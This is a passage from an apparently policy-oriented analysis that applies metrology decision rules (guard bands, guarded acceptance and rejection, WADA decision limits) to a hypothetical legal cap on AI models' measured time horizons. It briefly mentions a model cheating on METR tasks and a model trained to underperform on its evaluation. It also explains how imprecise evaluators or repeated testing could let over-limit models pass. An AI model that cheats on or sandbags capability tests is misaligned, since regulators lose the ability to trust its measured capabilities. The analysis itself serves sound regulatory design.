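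Switching to logs does not solve the problem, because zero on a log scale is the point where the horizon equals one unit, so the ratio depends on the unit chosen. With u = 0.35, U is 0.7. The natural log of 8 is 2.08, so an evaluator working in hours would report a ratio of 3.0:1. The same limit is 480 minutes, whose log is 6.17, so an evaluator working in minutes would report 8.8:1 and claim to satisfy a one-fifth cap easily. In days the limit is one third, so its log and the ratio are both negative. C_m does not work on a log scale either, because a horizon of zero lies infinitely far down the scale, which makes the tolerance infinitely wide.

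The solution is to treat a small uncertainty in log units as a relative uncertainty, since the two are nearly equal. A U of 0.1 is a factor of 1.105, or about 10%. Reading U = 0.7 as 70% of the limit gives a ratio of 1/0.7, or about 1.4:1, in any unit. But 70% is only a compromise, because a U of 0.7 is a factor of about 2, which is 100% upwards and 50% downwards. A statute would do better to state the cap as a factor. A cap of one third would then become e^(1/3), or a factor of about 1.4 in each direction.

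The table converts the usual caps into factors. Its last column gives the estimated number of task families METR would need, assuming that the width of the interval on the log scale is inversely proportional to the square root of that number.

| Cap on U | Factor each way | 95% interval around 8 hours | Task families |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (U = 0.7) | 2.0 | 4.0–16 hours | 79 (current) |
| One third | 1.40 | 5.7–11.2 hours | about 350 |
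| One quarter | 1.28 | 6.2–10.3 hours | about 620 |
| One fifth | 1.22 | 6.5–9.8 hours | about 970 |

An evaluator who concentrated on tasks near the limit would probably need fewer families than the numbers given here. When METR doubled its number of long tasks in January 2026, the interval for Opus 4.5 narrowed much more than the square-root rule predicts from the growth of the whole collection. Even so, a one-third cap would require a far larger collection than METR had.

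Inspectors of scales and fuel meters can meet their caps on measurement uncertainty because they have reference weights and measures that are much more accurate than the instruments they test. AI evaluators have no equivalent reference, such as a model whose time horizon is known in advance.

### Simple acceptance applied to METR's estimates

The next table applies the uncapped rule to six models. The probability of error is calculated from the part of the interval on the same side of the measured value as the limit. The last column gives the average factor by which the interval extends above and below the measured value. The figures for o3, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 predate METR's March 2026 correction.

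| AI model | Measured horizon | Result at 8 hours | Probability that the result is wrong | Factor each way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.0 hours | pass | under 0.1% | 1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | pass | 2.5% | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | pass | 17% | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 hours | fail | 20% | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | fail | 17% | 3.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | fail | under 2.5% | 2.5 |

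Opus 4.5 passes by a wide margin in hours, with a conformance probability of 86% using the symmetric u. If the March correction lowered its horizon by the full 20%, that probability would rise to about 96%. On METR's older tasks, the model's measured horizon was 4.8 hours, further below the limit than the later 5.3, but the wider interval lowered the probability to 79%. In all three cases, a regulator using simple acceptance would have recorded only a pass.

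None of the six meets a one-third cap, and o3 comes closest. The result then depends on the wording of the rule, so ILAC advises laboratories to specify in advance what to do when a measurement misses the required ratio. Several of UKAS's sample rules pass an item if the reading is within the limit and the uncertainty is under the cap, and fail it otherwise. Under that wording, the original GPT-4, which METR put at 3.5 minutes with an interval from 1.6 to 6.9 minutes, would fail an 8-hour limit. Another UKAS sample rule ends in "Retest". The *Decision Rule Policy* of NSAI NML, Ireland's national metrology laboratory, has a separate category, "Unc. > Spec", for cases where the uncertainty is larger than the specification and the laboratory cannot determine compliance.

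A legislature could loosen the cap on measurement uncertainty to a level METR has achieved, say a factor of 2.1 each way. o3, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 would then meet the cap and pass. Sol, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview would exceed it, because the intervals are widest for the strongest models. If exceeding the cap meant failure, the results would be the same as with no cap. If it meant "undetermined", three models would pass and the three that measured above the legal limit would get no decision.

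## Requiring clear evidence of compliance: guarded acceptance

Under simple acceptance, Claude Opus 4.5 passes the invented 8-hour limit, although there is about a one-in-six chance that its true horizon exceeds 8 hours. A regulator who finds that risk too high can keep the legal limit at 8 hours and set a lower acceptance limit, so that a model passes only if its measured horizon is below 8 hours by at least a set margin. Metrologists call this rule guarded acceptance, or sometimes "stringent acceptance", and call the margin the guard band.

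A model whose measured horizon falls inside the guard band fails because its developer hasn't shown compliance clearly enough. The failure isn't a finding that the model broke the law. With u = 0.35, a model measured at 6 hours still has a 79% chance of a true horizon below 8 hours.

### The case for a margin

Since a guard band lowers the public's risk by raising the developer's, it makes sense only if false acceptance is the worse error.

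There is a reasonable argument that wrongly passing an AI model is worse than wrongly failing one. A developer whose model is wrongly failed can come back with a more precise measurement, so the loss is mostly delay. If a regulator wrongly passes a model, millions of people may be using it before anyone notices the mistake, and if the developer has also published the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), nobody can recall the copies. But delay also harms people who would have benefited from the model. It is justified only if models with time horizons above 8 hours are dangerous, and measuring the horizon cannot settle whether they are.

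Guarded acceptance also removes most of the advantage that simple acceptance gives to a developer with an imprecise evaluator. If the regulator demands a 95% conformance probability and u is 0.6, a model with a true horizon of 12 hours passes only about 1% of the time, compared with 25% under simple acceptance. A model exactly on the limit has a 5% chance of passing whatever the uncertainty, and a model above the limit has a smaller chance. Trying several evaluators helps only a little. With three evaluators who use unrelated tasks and have u = 0.35, the 12-hour model has less than a 1% chance of passing at least once, compared with about one in three under simple acceptance.

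### ISO 14253-1 and its 2017 revision

The best-known guarded rule is in ISO 14253-1, an engineering standard for deciding whether a machined part meets its drawing. The older version described in OIML's text of JCGM 106 had a guard band of 2u, or twice the standard uncertainty. The risk that an accepted part was out of specification was highest, at 2.3%, when the part measured exactly at the acceptance limit, and fell to about 0.1% when it measured one standard uncertainty further inside.

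The third edition of the standard replaced that default in 2017, and a 2023 review confirmed this edition as current, according to ISO's *Geometrical product specifications (GPS)* (2017). India adopted the text unchanged, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Geometrical Product Specifications (GPS)* (2023) gives the new default as a conformance probability of 95%, which is a guard band of 1.65u for a normal distribution.

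The committee changed the rule because a fixed multiple of u doesn't give a fixed risk. If a part's lower and upper limits are only 4u apart, guard bands of 2u at each end leave the exact middle as the only acceptable reading. A part with that reading has a 2.3% chance of being too small and a 2.3% chance of being too large, or 4.6% in total. If the limits are far apart, a part that reads 2u inside one of them has almost no chance of being beyond the other, so the risk is 2.3%. The old rule was stricter for some parts than for others, which could raise production costs unnecessarily, according to an annex to the new edition. The new rule holds the risk at 5% and lets the multiple vary, from 1.96 when the limits are very close together to 1.65 when they are far apart.

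Shakarji and Phillips (2015), in *Understanding the ramifications of important proposed changes to decision rules*, defined the new guard band, then still a proposal, as the 95th percentile of the error distribution. In most cases this is 82.5% of the old guard band. The definition is useful for time horizons because it doesn't require a normal distribution.

A limit on time horizons sets only a maximum, so the multiple is always the smaller one, 1.645 before rounding. Choosing k = 2 would be stricter than the current standard. Other bodies still recommend something close to k = 2. UKAS, for example, describes a guard band equal to the 95% expanded uncertainty as typical, which gives a 2.5% risk.

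### Who carries the uncertainty

The standard's treatment of suppliers and customers may matter more to a legislature than its choice of multiple. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, measurement uncertainty counts against the party making a claim. A supplier who claims that a part conforms must show that it falls within the permitted range after the range is narrowed by the supplier's own uncertainty. A customer who claims that the same part is defective must show that it falls outside the range even when the range is widened to allow for uncertainty. Hiring an outside laboratory doesn't shift the burden, because the laboratory measures on behalf of the party making the claim.

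If a law required developers to prove compliance before release, the developer would be in the supplier's position, and uncertainty would count against it even if METR did the testing. If the law instead left a regulator to investigate models already on the market, the regulator would be in the customer's position, and uncertainty would favour the developer. The same 8-hour limit would allow very different models in the two cases, so a statute has to specify who must prove what, as well as the limit.

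The standard also warns that a reseller can buy a part that it cannot prove defective and then be unable to prove to its own customer that the part is good. A company that builds a product on another firm's AI model could have the same problem. The standard suggests that the reseller use the original supplier's proof of conformity. For an AI product, this would work only if the company hadn't changed the model in a way that lengthened its horizon.

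### The acceptance limit on a log scale

Let k be the number of standard uncertainties that gives the conformance probability the regulator wants, such as 1.645 for 95%. A model with a measured horizon y passes if

(ln T − ln y)/u ≥ k.

Multiplying by u and rearranging gives ln y ≤ ln T − ku. Taking exponentials of both sides turns this into y ≤ T·exp(−ku), so the acceptance limit is

A = T·exp(−ku).

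With T = 8 hours and u = 0.35, a 95% requirement gives A = 8 × exp(−0.576), or about 4.5 hours. With k = 2, A is about 4.0 hours.

| u | Factor between T and A at 95% | A at 95% (k = 1.645) | A at 97.7% (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.39 | 5.8 hours | 5.4 hours |
| 0.35 | 1.78 | 4.5 hours | 4.0 hours |
| 0.50 | 2.28 | 3.5 hours | 2.9 hours |

The guard band is a ratio because the uncertainty is also a ratio. At u = 0.35, the band below an 8-hour limit is 3.5 hours wide, but a law that fixed that width would set the wrong acceptance limit if the legislature later changed the legal limit. With a 2-hour limit, the acceptance limit would be minus 1.5 hours. With a 32-hour limit, a model could pass at 28.5 hours with a 37% risk of being over. Dividing the legal limit by 1.78 instead gives acceptance limits of 1.1 and 18 hours, and the risk at each is 5%.

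Treating u = 0.35 as 35% of the reading also gives the wrong acceptance limit. The limit A would satisfy A + 1.645 × 0.35A = 8, which gives 5.1 hours. On the log scale, a model that measures 5.1 hours has about a 10% risk of a true time horizon above 8 hours, twice what the regulator intended. The two methods agree closely for an instrument with an uncertainty of 1 or 2%.

Instead of using these formulas, an evaluator who has the stored bootstrap results can check whether the 95th percentile of those results is 8 hours or less. METR's published interval ends at the 97.5th percentile, so requiring the whole interval to lie below the limit would be stricter than the ISO default, with a risk of 2.5% instead of 5%.

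### A verdict that turns on three minutes

Small choices can matter a lot for GPT-5, which METR put at 3.57 hours in January 2026. The next table gives the acceptance limit in hours for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, with u calculated from either the whole interval or only its upper arm. The last row assumes that METR's March 2026 correction cut Opus 4.5's horizon by the full 20% and left the relative width of its interval unchanged.

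| AI model | Measured horizon | A at 95%, whole interval | A at 95%, upper arm | A at k = 2, whole interval | A at k = 2, upper arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.57 | 4.42 | 4.06 | 3.89 | 3.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.33 | 4.34 | 4.01 | 3.81 | 3.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, after a 20% cut | 4.27 | 4.34 | 4.01 | 3.81 | 3.45 |

At k = 2, GPT-5 passes if the evaluator calculates the standard uncertainty from the whole interval (u = 0.36), but fails by about three minutes if the evaluator calculates it from the upper arm (u = 0.41). The upper arm is the better choice here, but a law that specified only "two standard uncertainties" would permit both. Under the 2017 default, GPT-5 passes either way.

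With its first published figures, Opus 4.5 fails in every column. After the full correction, it would pass in one column by about four minutes. GPT-5's result also depends on which tasks are used. On METR's older collection, its horizon was 138 minutes with an interval from 68 to 281, which would satisfy any of these rules by hours.

Any rule with a sharp cut-off produces such cases, including simple acceptance, where they occur at 8 hours instead of 4. A guard band guarantees that the close calls happen among models that probably comply. Even so, the precision of the verdict is misleading. When the estimate for Opus 4.5 stood at 4 hours 49 minutes, a main author on METR's original paper wrote that he had no idea whether its true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. A regulator could at least write the method for calculating u into the rule, so that nobody chooses it after seeing the result.

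### The guard band in months

AI horizons grow quickly, so a developer might prefer to know the guard band's width in calendar time. The band spans a factor of exp(ku), or ku/ln 2 doublings, which is 0.83 doublings for k = 1.645 and u = 0.35. If the best models' horizons double every four months, a company at the frontier would reach the acceptance limit of 4.5 hours about 3.3 months before it reached the legal limit of 8 hours.

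METR's estimate of the doubling time depends on the period it covers.

| Period | Doubling time | Guard band at 95% | Guard band at k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 5.4 months | 6.5 months |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 3.6 months | 4.3 months |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 2.4 months | 2.9 months |

These doubling times come from the January table. The March correction probably lengthened the doubling times a little, because it lowered recent horizons by more than old ones. More recent evidence suggests they may now be shorter. METR spent August to October 2026 inside Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a possible range of 1.3 to 3 times.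 That estimate does not measure horizons directly, but if horizon growth sped up by the same factor, the 89-day doubling time would shrink to about 45 days and the guard band would equal little more than five weeks of growth.

As progress speeds up, the same guard band delays developers less. It also gives the public less warning, which matters if a regulator hopes the margin will leave time to prepare for stronger models.

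A guard band of 1.78 is only large enough to cover measurement error, and it shouldn't also have to cover improvements made after the test. METR says that an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, and at a four-month doubling time, two more weeks of training would add about 8% to a model's horizon. If a developer kept training and tested only every three months, the horizon could grow by a factor of 1.68 between tests. A regulator who wanted to cover that growth as well would need a separate safety buffer. Multiplying the two factors would lower the acceptance limit from 4.5 hours to 2.7.

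### A developer's own threshold

Anthropic also provides a current example of a measurement near a threshold that a company set for itself. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its models, refers to a threshold of "dramatic acceleration" in AI research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who read the assessment and the policy and thought Anthropic already appeared to have crossed this threshold.

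Suppose the threshold were exactly twice the earlier pace, another invented figure. METR used Anthropic's own index of benchmark results to estimate an acceleration of 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Under simple acceptance, Anthropic would be below the threshold. But the upper arm of the interval gives u = 0.20, so the probability that the true figure is below 2 is only about 60%. A 95% requirement would put the acceptance limit at 2 × exp(−1.645 × 0.20), or 1.44, and Anthropic would be well over it. The earlier estimate of 1.7 that Anthropic published with its Haiku 5.5 model would also have been over the limit, assuming a similar uncertainty.

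When a quantity is rising, a company without a margin can keep reporting that it is under the threshold until its best estimate crosses, by which time there is about an even chance that the true value has already crossed. A margin makes the safeguards start earlier, sometimes while the company is still comfortably below the threshold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it said the information could help other developers move faster. METR saw this evidence, so its interval of 1.5 to 2.8 reflects it, but outsiders cannot check whether the interval is wide enough. Under the ISO principle, this doubt would count against Anthropic if it claimed to be below the threshold, but a guard band calculated from the published interval doesn't account for it.

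### What honest developers lose

Guarded acceptance places a heavy burden on developers who obey the law. At k = 2 and u = 0.35, the longest measured horizon that can pass is about half the legal limit. Even at 95% confidence, which needs a smaller guard band, a model with a true horizon of 5 hours, well inside the limit, has only a 38% chance of passing. The number of lawful models that would fail depends on how many have horizons near the limit.

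A metrologist would reply that a developer can recover the lost range by measuring more precisely, because the guard band is proportional to u on the log scale. METR's own work is good evidence for this. When METR doubled its number of long tasks, the interval for Opus 4.5 narrowed, which raised the model's 95% acceptance limit from 2.3 hours to 4.0. If u fell to 0.2, the acceptance limit would be 5.8 hours and the 5-hour model would pass 76% of the time.

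The reply works less well for AI than for machined parts. A factory can buy a better micrometer and keep the benefit, but an AI developer would need new tasks. Reducing u from 0.35 to 0.2 would take about 240 task families instead of 79, and METR found both writing tasks and timing people on them very expensive. A developer also can't supply the tasks for its own test, since it could train on them. The new tasks would benefit every developer, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay. A fee on all developers who apply for approval would probably be a better way to fund the tasks.

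Rewarding more precise tests conflicts with treating every laboratory alike. If a regulator fixed one acceptance limit for everyone, say 4.5 hours, a developer who paid for a more precise test would gain nothing from it, and an evaluator with u = 0.6 could pass models at a risk of 17% instead of 5%. A regulator who wants both uniformity and an incentive for precision has to revise the common band as measurements improve and cap the uncertainty in the meantime.

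Better measurement may not be available for a much higher limit. With a limit of 32 hours and u = 0.35, the acceptance limit would be 18 hours, which is already above the 16 hours beyond which METR calls its measurements unreliable. The title of the November update by Kinniment and colleagues describes the capabilities that matter for AI research as "getting harder to measure". A regulator who relied on developers to narrow the guard band through better measurement would need the supply of long tasks to grow at least as fast as the models' horizons.

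## Requiring clear evidence of a breach: guarded rejection and undecided results

A regulator who fines a developer, or orders it to withdraw a model that people already use, is accusing it of breaking the law, and needs stronger evidence than one who withholds approval as a precaution because the developer hasn't proved compliance. The decision rule for this situation is guarded rejection. It sets the acceptance limit A beyond the tolerance limit T, which here is the legal limit, so an item fails only if its measured value exceeds T by a margin. According to OIML's text of JCGM 106, people often use this rule when they want clear evidence of a breach before they take "a negative action".

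### Why a sanction needs a margin

Without a margin, a regulator could punish a developer that obeyed the law. If u is 0.35, a model with a true horizon of 7.9 hours will measure above the invented 8-hour limit 49% of the time. The developer could protect itself only by staying far below 8 hours, which would lower the limit in practice. Guarded rejection also fits ISO 14253-1's principle that uncertainty counts against whoever makes the claim, because here the regulator claims that a breach occurred.

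On its own, however, the rule is very lenient. A model measured at 12 hours has an 88% chance of a true horizon above 8 hours, yet a regulator who required 95% certainty of a breach could not reject it. If the rule had only two outcomes, that model would count as accepted.

Guarded rejection therefore makes more sense for deciding whom to punish than for deciding what to allow. A driver who isn't ticketed for going slightly over the speed limit has not received permission to drive at that speed. A regulator could use guarded acceptance to decide which models may go on sale and guarded rejection to decide which developers to sanction. Some models would then be denied approval without their developers being sanctioned, and the law would need to specify what happens to those models.

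### A radar gun and a steroid test

JCGM 106 works through two examples of guarded rejection. In the first, police measure speeds with a radar whose relative standard uncertainty is 2%. The speed limit is 100 km/h, and because a ticket may lead to a court appearance, the police want a 99.9% probability that the driver exceeded it. That requires a margin of 3.09 standard uncertainties. The uncertainty is 2% of the measured speed v, so v appears on both sides of the equation:

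v − 100 = 3.09 × 0.02 × v.

Solving the equation for v gives v = 100/(1 − 0.0618), or 106.6 km/h, which the guide rounds to 107. A driver measured at 104 km/h gets no ticket, despite a 97% chance of having broken the limit.

The second example concerns nandrolone, a steroid that farmers may not use to make animals grow faster. Some animals produce it naturally, so the rules set a threshold of 2.00 micrograms per litre. A laboratory wants to call a sample suspect only if the probability that it exceeds this threshold is at least 95%. To find its measurement uncertainty, the laboratory adds nandrolone to ten clean samples at close to the threshold concentration and measures them. The results have a standard deviation of 0.20 micrograms per litre.

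The guide uses the t-distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal distribution, because ten samples give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. The multiplier is 1.83, which gives a margin of 1.83 × 0.20 = 0.37 and an acceptance limit of 2.37 micrograms per litre. With a normal distribution, the margin would be 1.645 × 0.20 = 0.33. A laboratory with a rougher estimate of its own uncertainty therefore needs a wider margin before it can call a sample suspect.

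The two levels of certainty match the consequences of a high reading. A high nandrolone reading leads to a second, confirmatory test, so 95% is enough, whereas a radar reading can lead directly to a penalty and so needs more certainty. The number of tests also matters. If a million drivers passed a radar at exactly 100 km/h, a 95% rule would wrongly ticket about 50,000 of them. Under the same rule, a regulator who tested ten AI models a year, all exactly on the limit, would wrongly sanction about one every two years. That is an argument for accepting 95% for AI models, though a wrongful sanction would harm a developer far more than a speeding ticket harms a driver.

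### Enforcing an 8-hour limit from 14 hours

On a log scale, the margin for guarded rejection multiplies the legal limit instead of dividing it:

A = T·exp(ku).

With T = 8 hours and u = 0.35, a regulator who wants 95% certainty of a breach can act when a model's measured time horizon is at least 8 × exp(0.576), or about 14.2 hours. For 99.9% certainty, the threshold is 23.6 hours.

| u | Sanction from, at 95% | At 99% | At 99.9% |
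|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 11.1 hours | 12.7 hours | 14.8 hours |
| 0.35 | 14.2 hours | 18.1 hours | 23.6 hours |
| 0.60 | 21.5 hours | 32.3 hours | 51.1 hours |

The radar formula, which treats u as a percentage of the reading, fails here. At 95% it gives 18.9 hours. At 99.9% it gives 8/(1 − 1.08), which is negative, so no reading would be high enough to show a breach.

METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so with u = 0.35 a regulator could enforce the 8-hour limit at 95% certainty but not at 99%. The highest legal limit it could enforce without relying on measurements above 16 hours is 9 hours at 95% certainty and 5.4 hours at 99.9%. A legislature that wanted near-certainty before any sanction would have to set a limit well below 8 hours or wait for tests with longer tasks.

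Even at 95% confidence, many breaches would go unpunished. A model with a true horizon of 12 hours, 50% over the legal limit, would measure above the 14.2-hour threshold only 31% of the time. To have a 90% chance of being detected, it would need a true horizon of about 22 hours.

Under guarded rejection, imprecise measurement also makes a model over the limit more likely to escape a sanction. If the rule requires 95% certainty of a breach, a model with a true horizon of 20 hours has a 17% chance of escaping when u is 0.35 and a 55% chance when u is 0.60. A developer that suspected its model was over the limit would therefore prefer the less precise evaluator, whereas guarded acceptance gives developers a reason to want precise tests.

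### One margin for every laboratory

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) prevents this for drugs that athletes may use in limited amounts, such as some asthma medicines. WADA's *Izšķiršanas robežas apstiprinātā eksogēno sliekšņa vielu daudzuma noteikšanai ar analīzes metodēm* (2020), a Latvian translation of the rules that took effect in April 2021, defines the decision limit as

DL = T + 1.645 × u_max,

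where T is the permitted threshold and u_max is the largest standard uncertainty that WADA allows any laboratory to have for that drug. For the stimulant ephedrine, the threshold is 10.0 micrograms per millilitre and u_max is 5% of it, or 0.5. The sum is 10.82, and WADA rounds it up to 11.0. Laboratories truncate their results instead of rounding them, so both steps favour the athlete.

The formula uses u_max instead of each laboratory's own uncertainty, so every laboratory has the same limit. WADA requires each laboratory's uncertainty to be no greater than u_max, so an athlete gains nothing from poor measurement. A more precise laboratory doesn't get a lower limit either. With an uncertainty of 3.6%, it could be 95% sure of a breach at a reading of 10.6, but it would still report 10.8 as negative. WADA gives up some well-supported findings so that the same reading leads to the same verdict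 at every laboratory.

WADA also forbids counting the uncertainty twice. If a reading is only slightly above the decision limit, the laboratory's interval may extend below that limit, and the athlete might argue that the result is inconclusive. WADA answers that the relevant comparison is with the threshold T, since the decision limit already allows for uncertainty. The same answer would apply to a developer who made this argument about a model measured at 15 hours, whose interval would extend well below 14.2 hours.

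An athlete can also lose the margin. In the 2021 edition, any concentration of the asthma drugs salbutamol or formoterol counts as an adverse finding if the sample also contains a banned diuretic or another masking agent, unless the athlete has an approved medical exemption for the asthma drug. A law on AI could similarly deny the margin to a developer that trained its model to do badly on the test.

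The formula has been stable for years. WADA (2021) announced a new edition that laboratories had to adopt by 1 January 2022. The announcement describes changes to the treatment of diuretics and a clarification about the stimulant cathine, but no change to the formula, which ILAC quotes from the 2014 edition. German Sport University Cologne's *Decision limits for doping substances* still lists the 2022 edition, with the date 1 January 2026. WADA has also revised its general standard for anti-doping laboratories, and the new version, the *2027 International Standard for Laboratories* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027.

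Applying the same rule to time horizons would require choosing a u_max. If it were 0.35, every evaluator would use the 14.2-hour limit, and nobody could base a sanction on a less precise measurement. METR's intervals for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos Preview give u = 0.53 and 0.48, so neither estimate could support a sanction. A u_max of 0.55 would allow both estimates, but sanctions would then start at 19.8 hours, where METR doesn't trust its measurements.

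Evaluators could solve part of this problem by also following WADA's practice on uncertainty. Anti-doping laboratories state their uncertainty for concentrations near the threshold, whatever the concentration in the sample. An evaluator could likewise state the uncertainty for models with horizons near 8 hours, which is probably smaller than the uncertainty for the strongest models.

WADA usually sets u_max from rounds of testing across many laboratories, so it includes differences between laboratories. AI evaluators have no such scheme. The nearest equivalent is METR's change of tasks in January 2026. Most of the tasks stayed the same, but the estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes.

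### Four outcomes instead of two

A regulator that uses one margin for approval and another for sanctions needs more than two verdicts. ILAC describes a rule with four verdicts, which puts a guard band of U = 2u on each side of the limit. The table shows this rule applied to the 8-hour limit with u = 0.35.

| Outcome | Measured horizon | Probability that the true horizon exceeds 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
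| Pass | up to 4.0 hours | 2.3% or less |
| Conditional pass | 4.0 to 8 hours | 2.3% to 50% |
| Conditional fail | 8 to 16.1 hours | 50% to 97.7% |
| Fail | above 16.1 hours | more than 97.7% |

In ILAC's sample wording, a conditional pass means that the reading was within tolerance but part of its uncertainty interval was not. A conditional fail means that the reading was outside tolerance but part of its uncertainty interval was within it. Neither outcome comes with conditions, and the wording leaves open what the recipient should do.

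The two conditional zones together cover a factor of four in measured horizon. If horizons double every four months, a developer at the frontier would spend about eight months releasing models that neither clearly pass nor clearly fail.

### Where four models would fall

An evaluator can also assign the four outcomes without choosing a common u, by comparing each model's published 95% interval with the 8-hour limit. A model passes if its whole interval is at or below the limit and fails if its whole interval is above it. Otherwise, it gets a conditional pass or a conditional fail, depending on its published horizon. The results below use an invented limit to illustrate the method, and they aren't findings about whether any of these models is safe or lawful.

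| AI model | 50% horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.6 | 2.0–8.0 | pass, at the very edge |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 | 2.8–12.2 | conditional pass |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 | 5–40 | conditional fail |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 | 8.5–55 | fail |

GPT-5 passes even though its interval ends exactly at the limit, because ILAC treats the tolerance limit as a permitted value unless the specification excludes it. If the law required a horizon "below 8 hours", GPT-5 would be a conditional pass. Opus 4.5 would remain a conditional pass even if METR's March 2026 correction lowered its whole interval by 20%, since the upper end would still be 9.7 hours.

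METR has warned about the other two estimates. It doesn't consider its figures for Sol robust, and the 11.3-hour estimate counts attempts that involved cheating as failures. Counting them as successes would raise the estimate and could turn the conditional fail into a fail. The estimate for Mythos Preview is at the edge of what METR can measure. The verdict on that model depends on the lower end of its interval, 8.5 hours, which is only half an hour above the limit.

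The verdict on Mythos Preview also depends on the method. The fixed guard band in the previous table multiplies u by 2, which sets the boundary for a fail at 16.1 hours, just above the model's reading of 16. With 1.96, the more exact multiplier for a 95% interval, the boundary is 15.9 hours and the model fails.

### What to do with an undecided result

A pass-or-fail rule gives every model a result, even if that result is often wrong. A rule that allows undecided results also has to specify who does what next, or developers and regulators will each interpret the omission in their own favour.

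Food testing and anti-doping deal with the problem differently. In food testing, a suspect nandrolone sample goes on to a confirmation procedure, which settles the matter. In anti-doping, a reading between the threshold and the decision limit counts as negative and brings no penalty, but the laboratory advises the authority to consider it when planning future tests, so the athlete can expect more attention.

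A law on AI models could combine these ideas with temporary duties. It might let a developer with a conditional fail keep serving existing customers but forbid it to publish the model's weights until a better measurement is available, since nobody can take weights back once they are published. A conditional pass might allow a full release in exchange for closer monitoring.

The law also needs a default outcome for results that are still undecided when the time for retesting runs out. If the default is approval, the developer gains from delay and has little reason to help the evaluator. If the default is refusal, a regulator can block a lawful model by being slow, and a shortage of evaluators can have the same effect. The ISO principle suggests refusal where the developer must prove compliance before release, and approval where the regulator must prove a breach afterwards. The deadline should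 be short in both cases, because a four-month test could end after the developer has replaced the model with one whose horizon is twice as long.

### Why rerunning the same tasks barely helps

Many laboratories can resolve an undecided result by repeating the test, because each measurement has its own random error and averaging cancels some of it. WADA requires a laboratory to average three separate determinations before reporting a concentration.

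Rerunning METR's tasks would repeat most of the original error, because most of it comes from which tasks are in the collection.

If the choice of tasks accounts for 90% of the variance u² and luck in the attempts for the other 10%, rerunning the same tasks an unlimited number of times would reduce u from 0.35 to 0.33. This would lower the point at which sanctions start from 14.2 hours to 13.8.

Treating the rerun as a new, independent measurement would be worse. An evaluator who did this would divide u by the square root of 2, get 0.25, and start sanctions at 12 hours. A model exactly on the legal limit would then face a wrongful sanction about 12% of the time, instead of the 5% the regulator intended.

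A useful retest needs new task families. If a second collection as large as the first gave results that agreed with the old ones, u would fall to 0.25, and the undecided range at 95% would narrow from 4.5–14.2 hours to 5.3–12 hours. The two cases above would still be undecided. If the estimates stayed the same, Opus 4.5 would need about four times as many task families for its whole 95% interval to fall below 8 hours, and Sol would need between five and six times as many for its whole interval to lie above 8 hours.

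### Testing until the model passes

Independent retests can resolve a doubtful case, but they also give a model over the limit more chances to pass. Suppose a developer could keep retesting on unrelated sets of tasks and needed only one pass. Under simple acceptance with u = 0.35, a model with a true horizon of 12 hours would have a 48% chance of passing within five tests and a 73% chance within ten.

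A guard band makes it much harder for a model well over the limit to pass through repeated testing, but not for a model just over it. If passing requires 95% confidence that the model is under the limit, a model exactly on the limit would have a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten independent tests. The regulator could also abuse repetition by testing until the model fails.

Under simple acceptance, a developer whose model measures just over the limit can benefit even from rerunning the same tasks. With the 90% and 10% split from the earlier example, a model that measured 8.5 hours would have about a one-in-three chance of measuring 8 hours or less the second time, though the rerun would add almost no information about its true horizon.

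One remedy is to fix the number of tests in advance and divide the permitted risk between them. If a developer may take two tests and needs to pass one, the regulator can demand 97.5% certainty on each. The total risk of accepting a model on the limit then stays at about 5%, and the acceptance limit for each test falls from 4.5 hours to 4.0.

Pooling all the results into a single estimate is better, provided the tests use different tasks. It raises the acceptance limit to 5.3 hours while keeping the risk at the same 5%. A lawful model with a true horizon of 5 hours would pass 60% of the time, compared with 47% if it had to pass one of two separate tests. Pooling works only if the evaluator registers every test in advance, because a developer could otherwise withhold bad results.

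Anti-doping rules also limit when a second measurement can overturn a finding. Laboratories divide an athlete's urine into an A and a B sample and use the B sample to check the A result. For the drugs in WADA's document, the B sample only has to confirm which substance was present, so a slightly lower concentration there doesn't clear the athlete.

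## Setting the acceptance limit from costs and the population of models

The rules so far use margins set by convention, but the best margin depends on how much damage each kind of error does and on how many of the submitted models lie near the limit. A regulator who could put figures on both could calculate the acceptance limit.

### The cost rule for a single model

Let L_FA be the loss from a false acceptance and L_FR the loss from a false rejection, each compared with the right decision. A correct decision then costs nothing. If a model's conformance probability is p, passing it carries an expected loss of (1 − p)L_FA, and failing it carries an expected loss of pL_FR. Passing is the better choice when

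(1 − p)L_FA < pL_FR.

Adding pL_FA to both sides and dividing by the sum of the losses gives

p > L_FA/(L_FA + L_FR).

The threshold for p depends only on the ratio of the losses. If a wrongful pass is 19 times as bad as a wrongful failure, the regulator should require p to exceed 19/20, which is the 95% rule. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which is simple acceptance. If a wrongful failure is 19 times as bad as a wrongful pass, the threshold is 5%, so a model fails only when the regulator is 95% sure of a breach. The 99.9% rule for speeding tickets implies that a wrongful ticket is 999 times as bad as letting a speeding driver go.

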